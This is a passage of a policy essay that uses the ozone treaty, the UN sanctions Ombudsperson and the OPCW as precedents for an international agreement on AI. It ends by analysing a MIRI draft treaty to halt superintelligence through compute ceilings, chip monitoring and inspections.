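A trade ban also has to be credible, and penalties often aren't, because they hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett argues that this ban was credible because members worried about leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty. Refusing to trade with outsiders protected the members' own industries as well as the ozone layer. He adds that a treaty able to deter countries from staying out can also deter cheating, because a country can gain no more by cheating than by staying out, and lesser breaches need only lesser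 penalties.

Members hardly ever had to use the import ban. Barrett's theory predicts this, but the same would be true if countries had joined for other reasons. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, when the ban and the fund were both new, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more. In Barrett's view, the ban enforced the treaty, and the fund made the ban fair because poorer countries lost nothing by joining.

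The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which had no comparable penalty, did much worse. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2006 they were 28% above the promised level and the government had given up on the target. Climate change is also a much harder problem, so the ozone treaty's trade ban does not explain all of the difference.

### A majority that can bind everyone

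The 1987 agreement would only have halved the use of CFCs. As the evidence of damage grew, the parties agreed in 1990 to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. They did this through "adjustments", which take effect without each country's ratification. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the 1992 adjustments bound all parties.

The parties must first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, it can pass with two-thirds of the votes, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. It normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice, even for those that voted against it. The original rule required the two-thirds to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, as the 1990 amendment published by UNEP shows, which favoured the heaviest users, mostly rich countries.

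Suppose 150 developing and 50 developed countries vote, which is close to today's membership. An adjustment needs 134 votes, including at least 26 from developed countries, so 25 developed countries can block the other 175. Developing countries are now numerous enough to block a change even without a special rule, but they could not count on this in 1990, when many of them had yet to join. No single country can veto an adjustment, whereas each of the five recognised nuclear states can block an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

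This transfer of authority is real but narrow. The parties can tighten limits by majority only for chemicals already on the treaty's lists. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. However, other members must treat a country that refuses the new limits as an outsider when they trade in that chemical. National courts also might not enforce every later decision. In 2006 a US appeals court declined to treat the parties' decisions on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, as law it could enforce against the US government.

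An AI agreement could use a similar vote to lower a ceiling on training runs, with one bloc for states that have leading developers and another for the rest. But if the first bloc contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both of them, so each would have a veto.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

Because governments report their own figures, the treaty's secretariat could not easily detect secret production. Emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, began to rise in about 2013, although governments were reporting almost no production. In 2018, scientists who routinely measured the atmosphere for a US government agency published evidence of the rise. Environmental investigators and journalists then reported that Chinese foam makers were still using the gas.

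Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Their main evidence came from monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where concentrations jumped when polluted air passed over. The team used weather data to simulate where that air had come from. According to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, most of the increase came from Shandong, Hebei and neighbouring provinces. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, an increase that accounted for 40–60% of the global rise.

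It therefore took about five years for anyone to publish evidence of the rise and six to trace part of it. Even then, nobody could say where the rest came from, partly because the monitoring network had gaps (The Conversation, 2019). If the factories had been far from any station, scientists might still have known that someone was cheating but not where.

Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants. In 2021 many of the same scientists reported that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level of about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019. The parties had not formally found China in breach or restricted its trade. Publicity was enough here, but the violators were firms breaking Chinese law. It would have less effect on a government that ran the forbidden activity itself.

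The ozone layer could also tolerate the delay, because a few extra years of emissions only slow its recovery.

### What would carry over to AI

Barrett called the initial conditions for the ozone treaty "unusually favorable". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the treaty's success to scientific agreement, known substitutes and economic arrangements that spread the costs. It warns that AI moves faster, involves more varied actors and affects competition more immediately. Governments could recreate some but not all of the favourable conditions for AI.

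People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas produced it. Many buyers of AI similarly want a new drug or working software, and specialised systems below an agreed limit might provide these. Public money could speed up the search for such substitutes, but substitutes would not satisfy a state that wants superintelligence for the power it would bring. They can also bring new dangers. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international AI body, cites the switch from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent, but HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the treaty's parties agreed to restrict them too.

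A few chemical companies made most CFCs and were also best placed to sell the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the one it closed. Governments could similarly let the few leading AI companies profit from safer products, though cheaper chips and better algorithms will make it harder to keep the number of leading companies small.

A trade ban is easier to copy. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips or rent out data centres to countries that stayed out, and fear of leakage would give them a reason to enforce the ban. It would be much harder to ban everything made with a forbidden AI system, because a drug designed by one would look like any other drug. The ozone treaty's members considered a similar ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, and dropped it when experts judged it impractical.

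The United States had good reason to cut CFCs even if no other country did. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes part of the treaty's success to this self-interest. An American government analysis put the benefits of acting alone at about $1.4 trillion, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, and the cost at about $21 billion. A government would pause AI alone out of self-interest only if it feared its own project more than losing the race, and a treaty cannot change whether the evidence supports that view.

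It would also be hard to ensure that AI's harms develop slowly, though a low ceiling on computing power would help. Suppose a secret developer could quadruple the computing power behind its systems each year, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. If the ceiling were one-hundredth of the dangerous level, others would have a little over three years to catch the developer, but nobody knows what the dangerous level is. Tracing the CFC-11 took about twice that long.

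The biggest difference from AI is that CFCs offered no military advantage. In the trade example, a country facing a treaty that everyone else has joined gets 8 by joining and nothing by staying out. If staying out also gave it a chance of dominating the others, and it valued that chance at more than 8, the trade ban would no longer be enough to make it join. The members could threaten something worse than lost trade, but larger penalties usually do more harm to the countries imposing them, which makes the threats less credible. A chip embargo could still hold most countries to an AI agreement, because most have no realistic prospect of winning the race. The few that do would need a stronger reason to join, such as fear of losing control of what they build.

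## How a UN sanctions list and a weapons inspectorate were held to account

A country that dislikes a decision under the ozone treaty can vote against it, bargain over money or leave. A person penalised by an international body has none of these options, and an inspector who offends a powerful member country may lose their job.

In 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people whose assets every state had to freeze. The committee gave him no hearing and was not accountable to the people it listed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that its members have no chemical weapons, was too accountable to one member. In 2002 the United States persuaded other governments to dismiss the OPCW's head, José Bustani.

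### A list with no hearing

The Security Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban in 1999 and soon extended them to Osama bin Laden and al-Qaida. A committee with one representative from each of the Council's fifteen members keeps the list of people and organisations under sanctions. In 2001 a government could propose a name with very little supporting evidence, and the committee added it unless another member quickly objected.

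The committee listed Kadi that October at the request of the United States, which accused him of financing terrorism. He denied it, and no court had convicted him of it. The committee did not tell him what evidence it had. The sanctions had no end date, and all fifteen members had to agree before a name came off the list, so the government that had proposed a name could block its removal. At first Kadi could not apply for removal himself and had to persuade a government to do it for him. From 2006 he could write to a UN office, which passed letters to the committee but had no power to assess them.

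In Grant and Keohane's terms, the committee was accountable to governments but not to the people on its list. Kadi could not demand an explanation, nobody had set a standard of proof, and the committee faced no consequences for a mistake.

### Kadi's two victories in Europe

No court can hear a claim against the Security Council, so Kadi sued the European Union, which had passed a regulation that froze the European assets of everyone on the UN list. In 2005 the EU's lower court dismissed his case. It reasoned that judging the regulation would mean judging the Council, which it could do only if the Council had broken one of the few rules of international law that bind even the Council. The European Court of Justice (2008) set that judgment aside.

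The higher court distinguished the regulation from the UN decision behind it. Because the regulation was EU law, it had to respect fundamental rights whatever its origin. The court announced in a press release, *The Court annuls the Council Regulation* (2008), that EU judges could review measures that carry out Security Council resolutions, and that the regulation infringed the rights of Kadi and a second claimant, Al Barakaat. Statewatch (2008) describes Al Barakaat as a Swedish foundation in a banking network that Somalis abroad used to transfer money.

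The judges accepted that the authorities could not warn suspects before freezing their assets, since the suspects would move the money. But the authorities had to give their reasons soon afterwards, so that the people affected could reply and a court could review the decision. Kadi had received no reasons in nearly seven years. The court gave the EU three months to supply reasons before the freeze lapsed, as Agence Europe's *Council must explain grounds for inclusions on list of persons and organisations* (2008) reports.

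The EU obtained a short summary of the allegations from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and renewed the freeze. He sued again and won in the lower court in 2010. The European Court of Justice upheld that result in July 2013. It found most of the allegations specific enough for Kadi to answer, but held that the EU had to show that at least one was well founded. The EU had produced no evidence for any of them. If evidence existed, the governments that had made the allegations held it.

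By then the UN committee had taken Kadi off its list, in October 2012, almost eleven years after adding him. The European judgments do not establish that the accusations were false. In 2012 an American judge upheld the United States' own freeze of Kadi's assets, under a standard more favourable to the government and with access to classified evidence. The US government lifted that freeze two years later.

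### Why the Security Council changed its procedure

The European court had no authority over the Security Council and did not claim any. It had influence because the Council depends on European authorities to freeze money in Europe, and those authorities have to obey European courts. If EU governments kept freezing assets under an unfair procedure, their own courts would stop them, but if they released the assets, they would breach the UN Charter, which obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions. Two of those governments, France and Britain, were permanent members of the Council and could press for a better procedure.

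In December 2009, fifteen months after the first judgment, the Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. In a 2010 judgment, the EU's lower court objected that a name still came off only if the whole committee agreed. The Council reversed that rule within nine months.

The timing suggests that the judgments mattered, though other pressures were growing too. Switzerland, Sweden and several other European countries had been campaigning for an independent review, and judges elsewhere were also uneasy. In 2009 a Canadian judge compared Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen on the list who was stranded in Sudan, to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns why he is being prosecuted.

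A regional court with this much influence can also weaken a worthwhile agreement. The law-journal article *Joined Cases C-402/05P and C-415/05P, Yassin Abdullah Kadi and Al Barakaat* (2009) reads the first judgment as placing the EU's core rights above any international obligation, including Security Council resolutions. The legal scholar Gráinne de Búrca, in *The European Court of Justice and the International Legal Order after Kadi* (2010), worried about the example this set for courts elsewhere. A court in a country that opposed the sanctions might use similar reasoning to release anyone's money. The three-month delay reduced this danger in Kadi's case because the freeze stayed in place while the EU corrected its procedure.

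An AI company could challenge a penalty in the same way, depending on who carried it out. If a coordinating body cut off a company's supply of ASML's chip-making machines, the ban would need Dutch or EU law behind it, so the company could challenge it in European courts. If American and Chinese agencies carried out the penalty by themselves, no outside court would have comparable power over them. American judges might still rule against their own government, but Chinese judges would be very unlikely to overrule the Communist Party's leaders on a question of national security.

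Kadi's long wait did little harm to the sanctions, because his assets stayed frozen throughout. A similar wait would do more harm to a wrongly punished company, which might go bankrupt without chips long before it won its case.

### How a petition to the Ombudsperson works

Anyone on the list, which now covers Islamic State as well as al-Qaida, can petition the Ombudsperson directly. According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *For Future Petitioners*, there is no set format and a petitioner does not need a lawyer. A case then goes through four stages:

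1. For four to six months, the Ombudsperson asks governments for information about the petitioner.
2. For another two to four months, the Ombudsperson discusses the case with the petitioner, if possible in person, and writes a report with a recommendation.
3. The committee studies the report, and the Ombudsperson presents it at a meeting.
4. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name on the list, it stays. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep it. A member who objects can also refer the case to the full Security Council within that time.

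The case of Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman, took nearly 14 months. The Ombudsperson sent his petition to the committee on 28 December 2023, spent six months gathering information and finished the report four months after that. The Ombudsperson presented it to the committee on 23 December 2024, and Dumont's name came off the list 60 days later. Petitioners who lose don't have to wait another 60 days after the presentation. In two other recent cases, the committee confirmed the listing the same day.

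The rule in the final stage dates from 2011. Previously, one government could keep a name on the list against the wishes of the other fourteen. Now, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, one government's agreement is enough to remove it even if the other fourteen object, unless the case goes to the full Council. The Council's resolution is unclear about what would happen if the Council deadlocked. As of May 2024, the committee had never overturned a recommendation, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson.

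The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today. A petitioner can therefore succeed by showing that the original accusation was weak or that he has since cut his ties with the group. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur soumis en application de la résolution 2734* (2025) reports that, by 28 March 2025, the office had accepted 112 petitions and completed the procedure for 105 of them. The committee had granted 72 and refused 33. Those 72 decisions removed 67 people, 28 organisations and one duplicate entry from the list.

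A success rate of 69% shows that the procedure gives petitioners a real chance. But it doesn't measure the share of listings that were wrong when made, because people with strong cases may be more likely to petition, and some who succeeded may have deserved their original listing. Some listed people may also not know that they can petition. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who was then Ombudsperson, thought this might explain why few cases came from some regions.

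### What the Ombudsperson still lacks

Governments decide how much classified information the Ombudsperson can see. By March 2025 the office had 22 standing agreements or arrangements for access, plus one special arrangement, but governments can share or withhold secrets whether or not they have an agreement. The full report on each case is confidential, and the petitioner receives only an edited version. Unlike a court, the Ombudsperson can only make recommendations. The office serves only this list, and people on the UN's other sanctions lists have to rely on a separate office that does not give them the same 60-day rule.

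The Ombudsperson's position is fragile. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2023) explained that the holder works as an "expert on mission" rather than a member of UN staff, and so does not receive a UN travel document. Some countries do not recognise a UN official's legal protections without one, which puts the Ombudsperson at risk when travelling to interview suspected terrorists. The Ombudsperson also does not manage the office's staff, who belong to a UN department.

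The UN's shortage of cash made matters worse. Malanjum reported in 2025 that he had cancelled an interview with a petitioner because the UN had no money for the trip, and the committee had to extend the deadline by two months. Slow translation delayed other decisions. His contract also became less secure, because it depended on budgets that the UN could approve only for short periods. He resigned effective October 2025, and Vera Ngassa, a Cameroonian judge, has since taken over, as NEB reports in *Cameroonian born, Vera Ngassa appointed UNSC Ombudsperson*. The office will expire in June 2027 unless the Security Council renews it, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

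Members of the Security Council could therefore weaken the review without voting against a recommendation, by underfunding the office or letting its mandate expire.

### Inspections that go ahead by default

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and created the OPCW, applies a similar default to inspections. Its members have divided the five functions more evenly than the Security Council has.

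| Function | Al-Qaida sanctions list | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit | The Security Council decides what conduct can put someone on the list | The convention forbids chemical weapons to every member |
| Checking | Governments, with advice from a UN team of experts | Inspectors under a director-general |
| Judging | The committee, with the Ombudsperson reviewing requests for removal | An Executive Council of 41 member states |
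| Punishing | All states freeze assets and ban travel | The conference of all members can suspend a state's rights or recommend joint measures |
| Changing or ending the rule | The Security Council, subject to a veto | A conference of members, at which one vote against blocks an amendment to the main articles |

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The director-general must tell the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. The Executive Council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote, but only within 12 hours of receiving the request and only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

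Stopping an inspection therefore takes the votes of 31 of the Council's 41 members. If the accused state led an alliance of fifteen members, and another fifteen sided with it to avoid trouble, their thirty votes would be one short and the inspection would go ahead. If each inspection instead needed a majority's approval, the other eleven members could never obtain one.

The same rule would let eleven members protect an inspection meant to harass a rival or steal its secrets. The convention reduces this danger by letting the accused state shield equipment and data unrelated to chemical weapons. Afterwards, the Executive Council considers whether the accuser abused its right and, if so, whether the accuser should pay some of the costs.

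The accused state also has longer than the 12 hours' notice to prepare. It can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them inside the site, although they can monitor the exits in the meantime. That may be enough time to hide documents, but traces of a nerve agent are much harder to remove. AI inspectors would need faster access, because a developer can quickly delete the records of a training run.

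No member appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention in its early years, but did not ask for an inspection. In 2021, 45 members questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. They used a milder procedure in the same article of the convention, under which a state has ten days to reply.

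*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes after a suspected chemical attack in the town of Douma. An inspection would have been lawful and killed nobody. But the OPCW was already sending a team to Syria under a different procedure. The team arrived in Damascus around the time of the strikes and waited about a week to enter Douma, partly because gunmen fired on UN staff who had gone ahead to check the area. A challenge inspection would have met the same obstacle, since a legal right of access would not have protected the inspectors from gunfire.

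States may avoid requesting challenge inspections because the accuser takes most of the political risk. It has to provide the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. It also invites a similar request in return, and if the inspectors find nothing, its accusation looks baseless. Although unused, the right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

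An AI agreement could spare governments from having to make an accusation by letting inspectors begin surprise visits themselves, or by choosing some sites at random each year. But inspectors with that freedom would matter more to powerful states, which would then have more reason to want control over who led them.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. In May 2000 the members unanimously gave him a second four-year term, which was to run until May 2005. In February 2002 the American representative asked him to resign, and he refused.

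The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* records that the United States then put a motion of no confidence to the Executive Council in March. The motion needed two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, and received 17, with five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special session of the conference of all members, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

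The conference decides by two-thirds of the members that vote for or against, so the abstentions did not help Bustani as they had in March. Had they counted, dismissing him would have required 66 votes, two-thirds of the 98 members taking part. The 43 governments that abstained were presumably unwilling either to dismiss him or to oppose the United States openly, but under this rule their abstentions let the dismissal pass.

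The United States accused Bustani of poor financial management, secrecy, negligence and destroying staff morale. The conference's decision referred only to a "lack of confidence in the present Director-General". Bustani told the tribunal that the conference had given in to political pressure, including an American threat to withhold funds. He has also said publicly that the United States wanted to stop him from bringing Iraq into the convention, because OPCW inspections there would have weakened the case for war. John Bolton, the American official who led the effort to remove him, maintained that the reason was mismanagement.

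Bustani took his case to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The tribunal hears employment disputes for many international organisations. The OPCW argued that its director-general was not a member of staff and that his dismissal was a political decision the tribunal could not review. The judges rejected both arguments. They held that ending an official's appointment early was an administrative act, even if the member states had political reasons for it.

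In July 2003 the tribunal set the dismissal aside. It held that a fixed term protects the head of an organisation from political pressure, and that this protection would be worthless if members could end the term whenever they liked. They could dismiss a director-general for grave misconduct, but only after he had a chance to defend himself before an independent and impartial body. Bustani was given no such hearing. The judges did not need to decide whether the American complaints were true or what had motivated them.

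The tribunal awarded Bustani the salary he would have earned up to May 2005, €50,000 in damages and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and a successor had already been in office for about a year. The OPCW had to pay the award from the budget that all its members fund, and the United States faced no penalty of its own. The ruling made a similar dismissal harder to defend in law, but a government willing to pay a few years' salary could still have an inspector removed.

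In February 2026 the same tribunal made an even smaller award when it ruled for two former deputy heads of the World Trade Organization whose contracts had ended early. According to Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, the organisation had to pay them an indemnity equal to three months' salary.

### Protecting inspectors' jobs and budgets

An AI inspectorate could give its head more protection by requiring an independent panel to hear and uphold members' accusations of misconduct before they could vote on dismissal. A deputy could take over any case connected with the accusation, so that a corrupt head could not use the delay to hide evidence. A single long term would also help, because the head would not need to please governments to be reappointed.

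An inspectorate's funding also needs protection. The United States pays roughly a fifth of the OPCW's budget, and it had already withheld funds from the IAEA in 1982. If the largest member pays 22% of an inspectorate's annual budget, a reserve equal to 44% of that budget would replace the member's payments for two years. Members could build up the reserve before inspections begin, when none of them has received an unwelcome report. But the larger the reserve, the harder it is for members to restrain an inspectorate that wastes money or exceeds its mandate, so they would also need independent auditors and the power to appoint a new head when the term ends.

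Neither a secure contract nor a reserve can stop a government from punishing an inspector personally. Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, handled Kadi's petition and later became a judge at the International Criminal Court. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned her for taking part in a ruling that authorised an investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan. An AI agreement could forbid its members to penalise officials for their work, and the host country could guarantee those officials a bank account. But banks that do business in dollars might still turn away anyone on an American sanctions list.

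## A draft agreement led by the United States and China to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty of fifteen articles to halt superintelligence. The agreement would begin with the United States and China, which would lead a coalition that as many other countries as possible would join. The treaties on nuclear weapons, ozone and chemical weapons, by contrast, all give dozens of states some part in running them. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California whose researchers expect a superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The team calls its numbers guesses and concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

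### Limits on training, chips and research

The size of a training run would determine how the coalition treated it:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model, apart from exceptions that the coalition approves.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first hand over its code and data for review and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
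- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Some developers had already used more than that by 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models from the same amount of computation.

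The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. Within 120 days, owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored site. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the team's calculation, it would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

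On the same assumptions, a larger hidden cluster of 100 chips would reach the banned level in about four months, and one of 1,000 chips would reach it in 12 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Some clusters could therefore break the limit before anyone found them. The low limit makes this less alarming, since the team does not expect a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and 2025 methods to be dangerous.

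That margin would shrink if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient chips. The coalition would classify this research as either controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or prohibited, meaning nobody may fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

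This replaces surveillance of home computers with surveillance of researchers. Inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. The team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. It would be much more intrusive for governments to watch everyone who might contribute than to watch the few hundred critical staff.

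### Checks that need a shared inspectorate

The United States and China would each run their own verification, using inspectors as well as satellites, spies and other intelligence. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections, keep a register of chips and pass everything it learned to both governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how much each kind of check could establish.

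| Task | What a state can do alone | What needs the other side's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Find data centres | Study satellite images, electricity use and intelligence reports | Visit declared sites and count the chips |
| Follow new chips | Control its own exports and watch for smuggling | Inspect factories and record every transfer |
| Rule out a large training run | Very little, unless an insider talks | Check the computations, limit the connections between chips, or fit monitoring devices |
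| Test a model | Test whatever version is public | Run agreed tests on secure chips that keep the model secret |

A satellite may show a new data centre without revealing whether it contains AI chips or what they are computing. One way inspectors can check the computing is to repeat part of a declared computation and see whether the results match. The inspected country would have to send some of its most sensitive code to a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak it. This check needs a shared facility more than any other, but Scher and Thiergart describe mutually trusted computers as "a tall order".

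Another method needs no access to code. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, while using a model to answer questions in text requires them to send out much less. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only slow connections between the groups. The chips could still run models for users but could not easily train a large model together. Inspectors would use cameras and their own checks to confirm that nobody had changed the cables. The method might fail if training techniques changed, and it would hamper legitimate work with images and video.

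Devices attached to the chips could eventually replace many of the visits. Scher and Thiergart think engineers might take one to two years to develop a secure processor that sits beside each existing chip, and another year to produce and install enough of them. But each side would have to be sure the other had not built in a secret way around the device. Until such devices exist, rivals would have to let inspectors inside.

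The inspectors need not all work for one organisation. The United States and China could inspect each other's sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties. A shared inspectorate matters more to other countries, because few of them could check either power themselves. In the MIRI draft, however, the Technical Body sends its full information only to the United States and China.

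### What happens after a suspected breach

A state accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. If the accuser was not satisfied, it could go to the Executive Council, which would govern the agreement and at first consist only of the United States and China. The Council could order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would then have 24 hours to open it. If the Council found a breach, it could require closer monitoring, order a state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

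The draft also permits "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware. A member may take them without the Council's approval if it has credible evidence that anyone, including a state outside the agreement, is breaking the main limits in pursuit of superintelligence. The member must use them only as a last resort, keep them proportionate and publish its reasons. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

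Every member of the Council must consent to an inspection, and the draft does not take away the vote of a member under suspicion. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. Both would still have inspectors at declared sites, so the veto would matter most for undeclared ones, where a surprise visit would be most useful. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, inspections go ahead by default and the accused state has no vote on stopping them.

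Copying that rule would not work in a council of two, because if the accused lost its vote, the accuser would decide alone. The Council would need more members, or would have to leave such decisions to an independent panel.

Suppose American intelligence finds signs of a hidden data centre in China, and China vetoes an inspection. The veto would look suspicious, although China might only be protecting a military secret. The United States could impose sanctions or attack, but it would have lost the chance to find out peacefully what was there. The two leading powers would each have to enforce the agreement against the other through the self-help that Grant and Keohane describe in the old European balance of power.

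A weaker state might face an attack over a much smaller breach. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and anyone who breaks the training limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be trying to create it. A university that trained a harmless model slightly above the limit would therefore meet part of the test for a Protective Action. The proportionality requirement should rule out bombing the university, but the attacker would be the first to judge what was proportionate.

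The later review offers limited protection. The Council needs consensus for "proactive" decisions, but the draft does not define "proactive". If a finding that an attack broke the rules counts as proactive, either the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

### From an elected council to two vetoes

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which MIRI published earlier, in September 2025, sets much the same limits on training and chips but proposes a different governing structure. A new International Superintelligence Agency would enforce the limits. The treaty's *Article III* provides for a conference in which each member state has one vote, and a council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats on the council, and the conference would elect the other ten.

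| Function | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit | Technical staff propose changes and a majority of the council decides | Technical staff propose changes and either power can veto them |
| Checking | The agency's inspectors, helped by national intelligence | American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence services, with the Technical Body |
| Judging | A majority of the council | The United States and China, apparently by consensus |
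| Punishing | Member states, alone or together | Member states, alone or together |
| Changing or ending the rule | No member state may object | The United States and China agree |
| Calling the body to account | The conference elects ten council members and controls the budget | Other members may make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years |

Scher and colleagues argue that the smaller council reflects the two countries' actual power and is more responsive because fewer governments have to agree to a change. They also expect that it may later admit others. The smaller council would make amendments faster. Under the September draft, any state that joined could have blocked an amendment, and there would have been 191 such states if as many joined as have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the November draft, two governments could quickly amend the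 agreement by themselves.

But many urgent changes would not be amendments. In both drafts, the head of the technical staff could lower the training ceiling immediately if delay posed a security risk, and the new ceiling would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The September council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote. With the minimum of ten members present, six votes would be enough. The November council's two members could probably decide faster than the September council's 15, but either could block approval and let the lower ceiling lapse, even if every other country wanted to keep it.

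The stronger argument for the November draft is that the United States and China might accept it. A majority could have outvoted both of them on the September council, much as the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted in the authority Baruch proposed. A government is more likely to open its data centres to foreign inspectors if it can veto changes to the rules. A halt would fail if either country stayed out, so the other members might prefer an agreement they do not control to no agreement.

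Other countries would give up a great deal of influence, however. Suppose a Brazilian university wants to train a climate model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The university would have to submit its code and data to the Technical Body, which would share information about the run with the US and Chinese governments. If the Chinese inspector refused permission, Brazil could complain to the Council, where China has a veto. The draft does not require reasons for a refusal or provide an independent appeal. In the September version, a request counted as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The agency could extend the deadline, but a state could appeal against excessive delay. The agency would also have kept information about the run to itself unless it found a breach.

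Taiwan would be in a harder position still, because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and China claims it as Chinese territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could promise to follow the agreement without formally joining, as it does with nuclear inspections. The Council could limit the total number of AI chips made each year, and members would need its consent to transfer chip-making equipment to one another. Taiwan would have no vote, while China would gain a say over Taiwan's most important industry.

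The two powers would also pay for the Technical Body, so other countries could not hold it to account by withholding money. Its director-general would serve for four years, renewable once, and could be dismissed by the Council at any time. If dismissal required consensus, the United States could not remove a director-general by itself. It did not act alone in José Bustani's case either, since he lost his job in a vote of many states. But the director-general would need both governments' support for a second term, and so would have good reason to avoid offending either.

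### How many judgments a ban contains

The MIRI draft shows that even a body that only enforces a ban has to make consequential choices for the world.

Choosing the ceiling means deciding how much benefit to give up for a margin of safety. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would let developers keep training models like DeepSeek-R1, which the draft would forbid. Measurements may show what a model of that size can do, but not how many useful products are worth giving up to avoid an unknown danger. A country with few doctors might value a new medical model more than a country with many.

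The definition of forbidden research is less precise. The draft exempts work on particular applications unless it advances general cognitive abilities, yet a better way to train a model on medical scans might also help to train a general one. The definition could also change, so research that began legally might become a crime. Each member state would have a representative in the division that sets the definition, which gives smaller countries one of their few roles in the system. However, the director-general could change it for 30 days in an emergency, and either the United States or China could veto a permanent change.

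The Technical Body could permit runs above the ceiling for activities such as safety testing, self-driving cars and medicine. Military and intelligence sites might also be exempted from some visits by foreign inspectors, because governments would not otherwise accept monitoring. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. They could keep selling these models, but a newcomer could not train an equivalent one. This resembles the privilege of the five recognised nuclear states, even though the newcomer could use any of the models that are publicly released.

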